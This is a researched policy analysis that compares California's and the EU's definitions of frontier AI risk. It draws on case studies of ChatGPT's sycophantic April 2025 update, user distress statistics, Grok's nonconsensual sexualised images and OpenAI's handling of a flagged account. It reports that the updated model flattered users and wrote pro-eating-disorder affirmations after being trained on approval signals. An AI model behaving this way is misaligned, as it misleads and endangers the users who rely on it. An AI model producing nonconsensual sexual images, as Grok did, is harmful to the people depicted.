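That leaves companies a lot of discretion. The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter, who led the drafting, may have wanted the extra risks to be read narrowly. They asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", and they expected the rules to cover about 5 to 15 companies. If the Commission agreed, a company would have a stronger argument for leaving out bias or job losses that older models could also cause.

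OpenAI's public compliance document lists only the four compulsory risks, and it has no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires them. The document summarizes a fuller framework, so it is weak evidence of what the company has told regulators. But it suggests that a company can review the wider list of risks without publicly adding any to the four.

European rules on incidents are also broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident can be a single death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, even if the AI system led to it only indirectly. According to BCLP, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

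### People affected by high-risk systems

Another part of the AI Act deals with "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets public benefits or credit. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services and some banks and insurers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. They must name the categories of people and groups its use is likely to affect, whether or not those people use the system themselves, and the specific harms they might suffer.

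This comes closer than the Code to the harm in the Obermeyer case. A public hospital that used a risk score to decide who was eligible for extra care would probably have to consider the patients the score might rank too low. The hospital, not the software's developer, would carry out this review. It knows its patients but may not know that the software predicts cost instead of illness.

### A bright line or an open list

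The two approaches give different answers for most of the eight harms.

| Harm | Catastrophic risk in California | Systemic risk under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A user dies after wrong medical advice | Out of scope | Company decides whether the wider risk of bad advice is systemic |
| A user becomes emotionally dependent | Out of scope | Company decides; public mental health is an example |
| A fake sexual image of a woman who never used the system | Out of scope | Company decides; such images are an example |
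| A novice makes a pathogen | In scope if it could seriously hurt more than 50 people | Company must assess |
| A biased score denies patients care | Out of scope | Company decides, if a general-purpose model produces the score |
| Workers lose jobs over five years | Out of scope | Company decides; economic security is an example |
| A model breaks into a firm's servers during a test | In scope only if the damage could be catastrophic | Company must assess loss of control and large cyberattacks |
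| A model runs an influence campaign before an election | Out of scope | Company must assess |

California's approach is easier to apply. A developer can check each part of the definition before it releases a model, and a court can do the same afterwards. Two companies with the same evidence should usually agree about whether an event is large enough and of the right kind to count. A short list of harms also keeps compliance costs down.

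The narrow definition may also have been necessary to get any law enacted. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the bill's successor as a way to start with structured transparency and build evidence for later regulation.

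That is a good reason to start small, but the Act will produce evidence mainly about the harms it covers. After five years, California's incident reports might show how often a model hurt someone while out of its developer's control, but not how many people had become dependent on chatbots or lost work to them. A legislature that waits for evidence about these slower harms will need another source.

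California's legislators knew about the harms they left out of the final definition. The committee's September analysis lists deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and workforce displacement among the problems that have already had "real-world impacts", and describes some other risks, including loss of control, as less established. It also discusses the Zurich experiment on Reddit and says that large-scale manipulation of this kind could undermine democratic institutions. The final definition includes loss of control but not political manipulation.

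This choice has a reasonable defence. Governments can observe job losses as they happen and respond with training or benefits, but they may have no second chance after an engineered pandemic. A law that requires companies to look ahead is most useful where waiting for proof would do the most harm. The Act also leaves companies' duties under other laws in place, so California can deal with bias or deepfakes separately.

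The advantage of the EU's open list is that its drafters didn't have to predict every serious harm in 2025. If a new kind of dependence or discrimination appears, a company should add it to its assessment without waiting for an amendment. Companies also know the most about how people use their models. If a company discovered widespread harm to its users' mental health, California's law would not require it to assess that harm as a catastrophic risk. The Code gives the company a reason to investigate and a place to report what it finds.

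The weakness is that the company has an incentive to leave risks out, because each one it adds means more tests, more documents and possibly a delayed release. To challenge an omission, the AI Office would have to show that the company had misjudged whether an impact was "significant" or whether a risk was specific to advanced capabilities, and reasonable experts could disagree about both. In 2025, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs thought the Office had exceptional staff but too few of them, and endorsed a plan to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

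California's definition is clear, but it is easier to apply than to enforce. Officials need the facts first, and the developer holds the test results, which nobody outside has to audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

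The EU could make its list easier to enforce by requiring companies to publish a short explanation whenever they leave out one of the appendix's examples. The AI Office would still have to judge the reasons, but outsiders could compare them. For example, if one company assessed emotional dependence and a rival with a similar product did not, the rival would have to explain why.

### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

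The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand information, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act originally required fundamental-rights assessments from August 2026 too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses. Under the proposal, the rules for most of the uses that need such an assessment would start by December 2027 at the latest.

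In the United States, the main threat to the state laws is federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed every federal move of this kind since December 2025. EPIC's argument that no president or agency can erase state AI laws would not stop Congress, which can override them by passing a statute.

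Members of Congress have drafted two AI bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a House draft in June 2026 that would override some state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about advanced AI. A Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.

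The midterm elections of November 2026 did not settle the matter. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard, but expects the patchwork of state laws to survive them.

According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the House draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Together, these provisions would weaken the best argument for a narrow definition, which is that other laws can deal with the harms it leaves out. If Congress defined catastrophe as California does, a state might have to wait three years to require developers to assess their models for emotional dependence or bias.

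## ChatGPT and harm to its own users

Neither California's law nor the EU Code clearly requires a company to assess the risk that a chatbot will slowly make its users' lives worse. Whether anyone checks a new version of ChatGPT for this risk therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own release process. In April 2025, OpenAI used that process to approve an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, but withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, or too inclined to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them.

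### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

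The problem arose in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI initially assessed that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

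By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from users' reactions that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It did not report how many users, if any, were harmed in the meantime.

### Why the release tests missed it

The update had passed through four main kinds of check.

| Check | What it looked at | Result for the April update |
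|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

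OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec discouraged the behavior, but no release test tracked it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

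The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm caused by users, but in this case the user was the person at risk. OpenAI also tested for some kinds of bad behaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. No step in the process would have counted the harm a sycophantic model could do to people, and nobody had concluded that this harm was unlikely or worth accepting.

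The staff testers came closest to catching the problem. They complained mainly about tone and style, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few people had a vague bad feeling about it. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI had some reason to go ahead, since a company that stopped every time a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But delaying a personality update would have done OpenAI very little harm.

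The trial with users was almost certain to miss the problem. People tend to like flattery, so a more sycophantic model should get more approval. The trial also relied partly on the same thumbs-up data that had helped cause the problem in training, so the same error could pass both stages. And it was too short to show what months of flattery do to someone. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

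After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible launch-blocking problems. It said it would block a launch even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. The promise to act on such evidence may matter more than the new tests, because in April the company had some evidence of the problem and gave it too little weight.

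### How many users show signs of distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentages of weekly users who show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder, a news site, used that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

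| What the conversations show | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Signs of possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows together would count some people more than once. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and 2.96 million, if they do not overlap at all. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly figure either, because many of the same people probably come back each week.

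OpenAI got these figures by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and then searching for matches in real use. Such rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so the total would be more than double the true number. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and warned that its estimates might change materially, but it did not publish its own detector's error rates.

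The figures also describe what people type, not diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. OpenAI pointed out that psychosis and suicidal thoughts exist in every society. Among 800 million users, there would be many cases of both even if ChatGPT had no effect on either.

Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a little different, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But attachment is not always harmful. OpenAI tries to separate healthy use from attachment that comes at the expense of someone's relationships, obligations or well-being, and its estimate covers people who may be attached in this harmful way.

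### A hypothetical death toll

Nobody knows how many deaths, if any, ChatGPT causes. But a made-up rate can show how large a harm spread over many separate cases could become without ever triggering a rule like California's, which is about single incidents.

Suppose the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning are the same people all year. Suppose also that bad replies cause one extra death a year for every 10,000 of them. The number of deaths is the size of the group multiplied by the added risk:

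1,200,000 × 1/10,000 = 120 deaths a year

That is more than twice California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Any extra risk above 1 in 24,000 would be enough to pass that threshold within a year. At 1 in 600, the total would reach 2,000, enough to meet the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Yet California's definition would leave out all 120 deaths, because about ten would occur each month, in different countries and after different conversations. The European incident rules can cover a single death, but someone first has to connect it to the model.

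ChatGPT may also prevent some suicides, for example by persuading people to call a crisis line. If it prevented 300 deaths a year while causing 120, shutting it down would lead to 180 more deaths a year. That would be a good argument against banning chatbots, but it wouldn't justify releasing a bad update, because a release reviewer is choosing between two versions of the same product. If the older version also prevents 300 deaths but causes only 20, releasing the new one would lead to 100 more deaths a year, even though ChatGPT would still prevent more deaths than it caused.

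### Cause, coincidence and the lawsuits

People in distress seek out chatbots, so it is hard to say whether a chatbot caused a particular death. If lonely people use ChatGPT more than others do, heavy users will be lonelier on average even if ChatGPT has no effect on their loneliness or slightly reduces it.

In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomised trial in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). The participants sent more than 300,000 messages.

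People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and this result attracted the most attention. However, participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so this is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction.

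The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. It is decent evidence that a chatbot's design makes some difference. The trial lasted four weeks, which is a short time for dependence to develop.

Another 2025 trial also found a benefit. Dartmouth researchers gave people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Clinicians monitored the conversations, so the result is weak evidence about unmonitored, general-purpose chatbots.

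OpenAI is best placed to run the missing experiment, because it already compares versions of ChatGPT by giving a new one to some users and not to others. If it assigned users at random, distressed users would be about equally common in both groups, and a difference in later signs of distress would suggest that the model caused it. The experiment would have to be large. If 0.15% of users normally show signs of suicidal planning, detecting a one-tenth rise in that rate would take about a million users in each group by the usual statistical standards. The "small number" of users in OpenAI's ordinary trials is probably far too few, but two million people is only 0.25% of its weekly users.

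A serious objection to such an experiment is that it would expose people to a version that might be worse for them. But in April 2025 OpenAI released the worse version to everybody, without a comparison group, and learned much less than it would have from an experiment.

Courts assess causation in individual cases. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that several families have brought wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT coached teenagers to kill themselves or failed to respond properly to their suicidal feelings. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the best-known suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in August 2025. OpenAI has denied their allegations.

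A lawsuit can address a harm that release reviewers left out, but only after somebody has been hurt, and usually one person at a time. Statistics about diffuse harm may not help the families much. Suppose that 1,200 people in the group above would have died anyway and bad replies add 120 deaths. The chance that ChatGPT caused any given death is then 120 in 1,320, or about 9%. An American civil court generally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 1,320 families would lose on the statistics alone, including the 120 whose relatives died because of the replies. The families' best evidence is the conversations, which can show what ChatGPT wrote to a particular person and when.

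### New tests without a published pass mark

OpenAI had tested its models on self-harm and suicide for years. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as delusions, psychosis and mania, to the standard tests for future releases. The company's release reviewers now had to formally assess a slow, diffuse harm. OpenAI didn't need to change the five criteria in its Preparedness Framework, because it runs these tests under its other safety policies.

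OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model by the share of their replies that are acceptable. In each test, the model replies to a difficult conversation, and another AI model judges whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policies.

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
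| Self-harm, user's intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The two new tests did not exist when OpenAI released the August version. When the company later ran them on that version, the model's replies were unacceptable by the new standard in nearly three-quarters of the mental health tests.

The contrast exaggerates both how bad the August model was and how much the October one improved. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were bound to be low. A new model that merely made different mistakes would have looked better. OpenAI also warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

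Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test, which implies that unacceptable replies about emotional reliance fell by 95%. OpenAI reports that the new model gave 42% fewer undesired answers when clinicians rated replies to 507 difficult conversations of this kind. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the clinicians used the older GPT-4o as their baseline. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across the three subjects, so even a perfect automated grader would have no settled standard to match.

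All these tests measure what the model writes, so we cannot tell from the scores whether users then become less dependent or less ill.

By 2026 the tests had become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, describes conversations in which the model has to detect from the whole exchange that a user may be planning self-harm or violence, because no single message reveals it. The card also covers mental health tests in which a simulated user keeps pressing the model over many turns, which is closer to how dependence develops than a test with one reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October card for two related models, includes another test, MentalHealthBench.

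Neither the 2025 addendum nor the Astra card's account of its tests on difficult conversations gives a pass mark. The Astra card mentions a "safety bar" but gives no number for it, so a reader cannot tell what score would have made OpenAI hold Astra back. The card mainly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did as well or better on every safety test, but that is reassuring only if GPT-5.6 Sol was good enough.

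OpenAI could announce, before it runs each new set of tests, which result would delay a release. A fixed pass mark may not work, because the company replaces its tests with harder ones once models score close to 100%, so a mark of 95% might be too lenient one year and impossible the next. But without a threshold announced in advance, reviewers who see a disappointing score are roughly where they were in April 2025, weighing a worrying sign against a product that users like.

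These harms also get little prominence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of Astra's launch, and none mentions emotional reliance or mental health by name. The closest one is about higher-risk conversations and users under 18. Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity partly justifies this.

### Teenagers and the promised safety report

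OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. The Astra card reports tests for these users on six subjects, including emotional reliance, self-harm and eating disorders, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's charity Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but the alerts meant to warn parents about dangerous conversations mostly failed to arrive, with only two across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety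 Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links parents' accounts to their children's.

Both sets of results could be right. A model can reply well to a suicidal teenager while the separate system that should alert a parent does nothing, and the model would still get full marks on a test that grades only replies. A reviewer who may assess only the model will miss failures in the rest of the product.

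On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced a regular Community Safety Report. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The report will explain how OpenAI detects and responds to dangerous behaviour, with anonymised examples and some data. OpenAI also disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, but not their outcomes.

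According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI presented the report as being about violence prevention, so the report may not cover emotional dependence. It would be an obvious place to update the October 2025 percentages, since a single estimate cannot show whether the number of users in distress is rising or falling. However, OpenAI has warned that changes in its methods may make later figures hard to compare with the first.

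## Harm to people who never used the system: Grok's images and an unreported threat

OpenAI can learn something about how ChatGPT affects its users by reading their conversations or running trials with them. These methods reveal little about people who have never used the product. In January 2026, regulators in several countries began investigating Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because of sexualised pictures of such people. A month later, an 18-year-old in Canada killed eight people, and it emerged that OpenAI had closed the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

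### Sixteen days of image editing on X

Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network. Anyone can ask it for a picture by tagging it in a post, and Grok posts the result publicly. On 29 December 2025, X added a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, or to show them in bikinis or sexual poses.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January. This didn't protect people in photographs from users willing to pay, though it may have left investigators a payment record to follow. On 14 January, X added technical limits on undressing people in images. The limits also applied to subscribers, according to the announcement quoted in PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*.

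The limits did not fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

Musk's companies blame the users. SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of his company SpaceX, said that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) also reports a lawsuit in which Virginia's attorney general claims that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users. No court has ruled on that claim. The phrase "found ways to misuse" understates how easy the misuse was, since users could get what they wanted by typing a one-sentence request.

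### How many images

Two groups separately estimated how many sexualised images Grok made. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this estimate covers nine days.

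The other estimate is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) explains that the group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted publicly over 11 days, and used AI to help sort them. It classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that makes about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

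Each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X, so the figure for children rests on only about 100 images. Chance alone could put the true number between roughly 18,500 and 27,500. Sorting mistakes could matter more. If the software mistook one in every 200 sexualised adults for a child, and nobody checked its choices, those mistakes would account for about 65 of the 100 images. The software could also have missed children who looked older.

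The estimates don't give the number of victims, because a classifier cannot tell from an image whether the person in it is real or consented, and one woman may appear in hundreds of images. The sample also leaves out anything that users made privately in Grok's own app. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The sample doesn't support "at least", because 23,000 is the middle of a range and the law decides which images count as abuse material. Even the low end of the range, 18,500 images in 11 days, would be one every 51 seconds.

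### What xAI's framework covered

xAI had a safety framework at the time. The version that xAI (2025) published in August, its *Risk Management Framework*, covered malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use it concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

On 30 December, the day after the editing feature appeared, xAI (2025) updated the document and renamed it the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. The new version adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and kept the same two categories. Neither version mentions sexual images.

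The December framework sets two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. An image editor could meet both conditions and still remove the clothes from a photograph of anyone a user chose.

xAI's closest thing to a relevant rule is its "basic refusal policy", under which it trains its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit a crime posing "risks of severe harm to others". A request for an image that undresses a child surely falls under this policy. Requests involving adults are less clear, partly because the law varies. In Britain, for example, sharing such an image of an adult without consent was already a crime, but creating one became a crime only on 6 February 2026.

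So the framework covered some of this harm in principle, but it set no test or pass mark for it. The automatic filters it describes are for weapons and cyberterrorism. xAI may have had separate rules for images, as OpenAI does for many harms outside its Preparedness Framework, and SpaceXSI's statement refers to safeguards that users tried to break. But nothing in the framework would have required a reviewer to hold the feature back.

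The pass mark used for biology would have been too low for sexualised images. If users had made 3 million requests for them and Grok had fulfilled only 1 in 20, it would still have posted 150,000. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for pathogen requests if very few people make them and fewer still could use the answers, but every fake sexualised image of a real person hurts somebody.

The framework did offer one way to catch the problem after release. xAI wrote that it monitors Grok's public conversations on X and responds rapidly to risks, and that third-party reports work better on social networks, where other people can see the activity, than in private chats. Grok's images were public from the first day, which was close to the best case for such monitoring, but the technical limits still took 16 days.

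xAI (2026) replaced the framework in June. The new version has four main risk domains, which match the EU Code's compulsory four, and fake intimate images are not one of them, although the Code's appendix gives them as an example. It does say that xAI may run new evaluations if a model's integration into the company's systems materially increases risk, and it lists feedback from third parties among the ways of spotting incidents. Either could have helped in December.

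### Why companies miss people outside the product

A woman whose photograph Grok has altered may not know that the altered version exists. Even if a friend tells her, she may not have an X account to report it from. Many of the people pictured presumably used X and could complain there, but they hadn't asked Grok for anything, so the company would receive their complaints as reports about a post rather than feedback on a model.

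User research also leaves out the woman in the picture. A trial like the one OpenAI ran before its sycophantic update would record a thumbs-up from the man who got the picture he wanted but no response from her, so a tool that was better at undressing people would score higher.

Someone whose only involvement with a chatbot is that a photograph of her is online has not agreed to any terms of service. The usual argument for letting adults judge a chatbot's risks for themselves is that they can stop using it, and this doesn't apply to her because she never used it.

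The company also has less to lose when the people harmed aren't customers, because they have no subscription to cancel. Harm to them costs the company money only if it leads to lawsuits, fines, lost advertising or a public outcry. An outcry did get results in January 2026, but by then Grok had made millions of images. If it had made 50 a week, each woman would have been hurt just as badly, and probably few people would have heard about it.

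### Whom the regulators can protect

Laws can make a company count people it would otherwise overlook, but they too are often written to protect users, viewers or customers. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Three weeks later it said it could not investigate illegal images created by Grok's separate app, because the Act mostly covers what people share with one another or find through a search. Ofcom could investigate an image once someone posted it on X, but if a user made the same image in the app and kept it, the only rules likely to apply were those that stop children from seeing pornography.

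Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, as of 14 October, Ofcom had found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X, and X had fixed this. The fix protects children who might see pornography, but not the people who appear in it, and Ofcom said the fault was not directly connected to the reports that prompted the case. Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent. By that date it had issued no provisional finding against X, and it promised an update later in the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

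The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had done so for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. In them, X treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of keeping children off the platform or checking their age, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

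She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had no right to leave it out. That seems correct for a chatbot that posts on X from its own account, but the Commission had not decided by early December 2026. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week, and under a ban a company cannot decide for itself whether the harm is large enough to count.

Data protection law fits non-users better because it protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, and a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data. The British regulator, the ICO (2026), opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into X two weeks later.

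American officials have relied on several kinds of law. On 16 January, the California Attorney General demanded that xAI stop immediately (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026), and California was still investigating a month later (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Women depicted in the images can also sue for themselves, and a class action began on 23 January (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued in November under consumer protection statutes, so they argue that the companies harmed consumers, although many of the people in the pictures had bought nothing.

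A group of attorneys general from across the country also wrote to xAI. One of their four demands, listed in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, was that X let all its users control whether Grok may edit their content. This is sensible, but it does not help a woman without an account if somebody else uploads her school photograph. She would be protected by another of the demands, that Grok lose the ability to make nonconsensual, sexually explicit images.

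### The account OpenAI closed

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school, and then committed suicide. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated monitoring had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to tell Canadian police.

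OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting. Its rule at the time was to refer a user to the police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had judged that the conversations did not show such a risk.

Harm to strangers was therefore in scope, but OpenAI judged that the harm was not likely or imminent enough to report. It was arguably right about the timing, since the attack came about eight months later. But imminence is a poor test when the company is about to close the account, because it can then no longer use that account to see whether the danger grows. OpenAI later found that the suspect had opened a second account, which it had not connected with the first.

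Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed the rule. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. Specialists in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases, and OpenAI set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. It said it would have reported the account under the new rule.

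Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the suspect's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away, then returned them. A report about violent conversations might have led them to look into the suspect again, or it might have added little to what they already knew.

xAI's December framework also depended on the word "imminent". If the company learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, it might notify the police if it thought this was warranted. The June 2026 version drops that step from its list of responses, and promises instead to send authorities an incident report where the law requires one.

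### Privacy and false alarms

OpenAI defended its old rule by citing users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause young people and their families. This is a serious argument because so few users are dangerous. Suppose 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and OpenAI can choose between two rules.

| Rule | Planners reported | Innocent users reported |
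|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 of 80 | 800 (1 in a million) |
| Loose | 72 of 80 | 8,000 (1 in 100,000) |

The looser rule finds 32 more planners but also sends the police the names of 7,200 more innocent people, or 225 for each extra planner. Some of those people will be novelists or teenagers showing off. Others will be ill, and a visit from armed police can be dangerous for them. If users expect to be reported, those with violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have persuaded them to get help.

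However, 32 attacks might kill many people, none of whom agreed to bear that risk to protect a stranger's privacy. They can't protect themselves because they don't know about the threat, and the company may be the only one that does. A referral is also not a conviction, since police can check whether the person has access to guns and decide to do nothing.

How many innocent people it is worth reporting to find one attacker depends mostly on what the police do with the names. Reporting 225 may be acceptable if police make a careful phone call to each, but it seems much harder to justify if they break down doors. OpenAI controls what it reports but not how police respond, which is a reason to tell them how strong the evidence is instead of only giving them a name.

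OpenAI has not published the outcomes of its referrals, so outsiders cannot tell whether its new rule is too loose or still too strict. Relaxing the requirement that a threat be imminent, while still requiring credible evidence, seems the right change, because a plan for next spring is no less dangerous to its victims than a plan for tomorrow.

### What a reviewer could have checked before release

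Grok itself made the harmful images and published them. Once a user had typed the request, nobody else had to decide anything, so the harm was direct by almost any definition. A reviewer could have tested for it in an afternoon by asking Grok to undress adult volunteers in photographs and counting how often it complied.

Testing for sexual images of children is harder. Under British law it is a crime to possess such an image even if software made it, so a tester who got the tool to produce one could be breaking the law. A reviewer could instead make harmless requests, such as swapping one coat for another in an ordinary photograph of a child, to check whether the tool recognises the child and refuses any change to the child's clothes.

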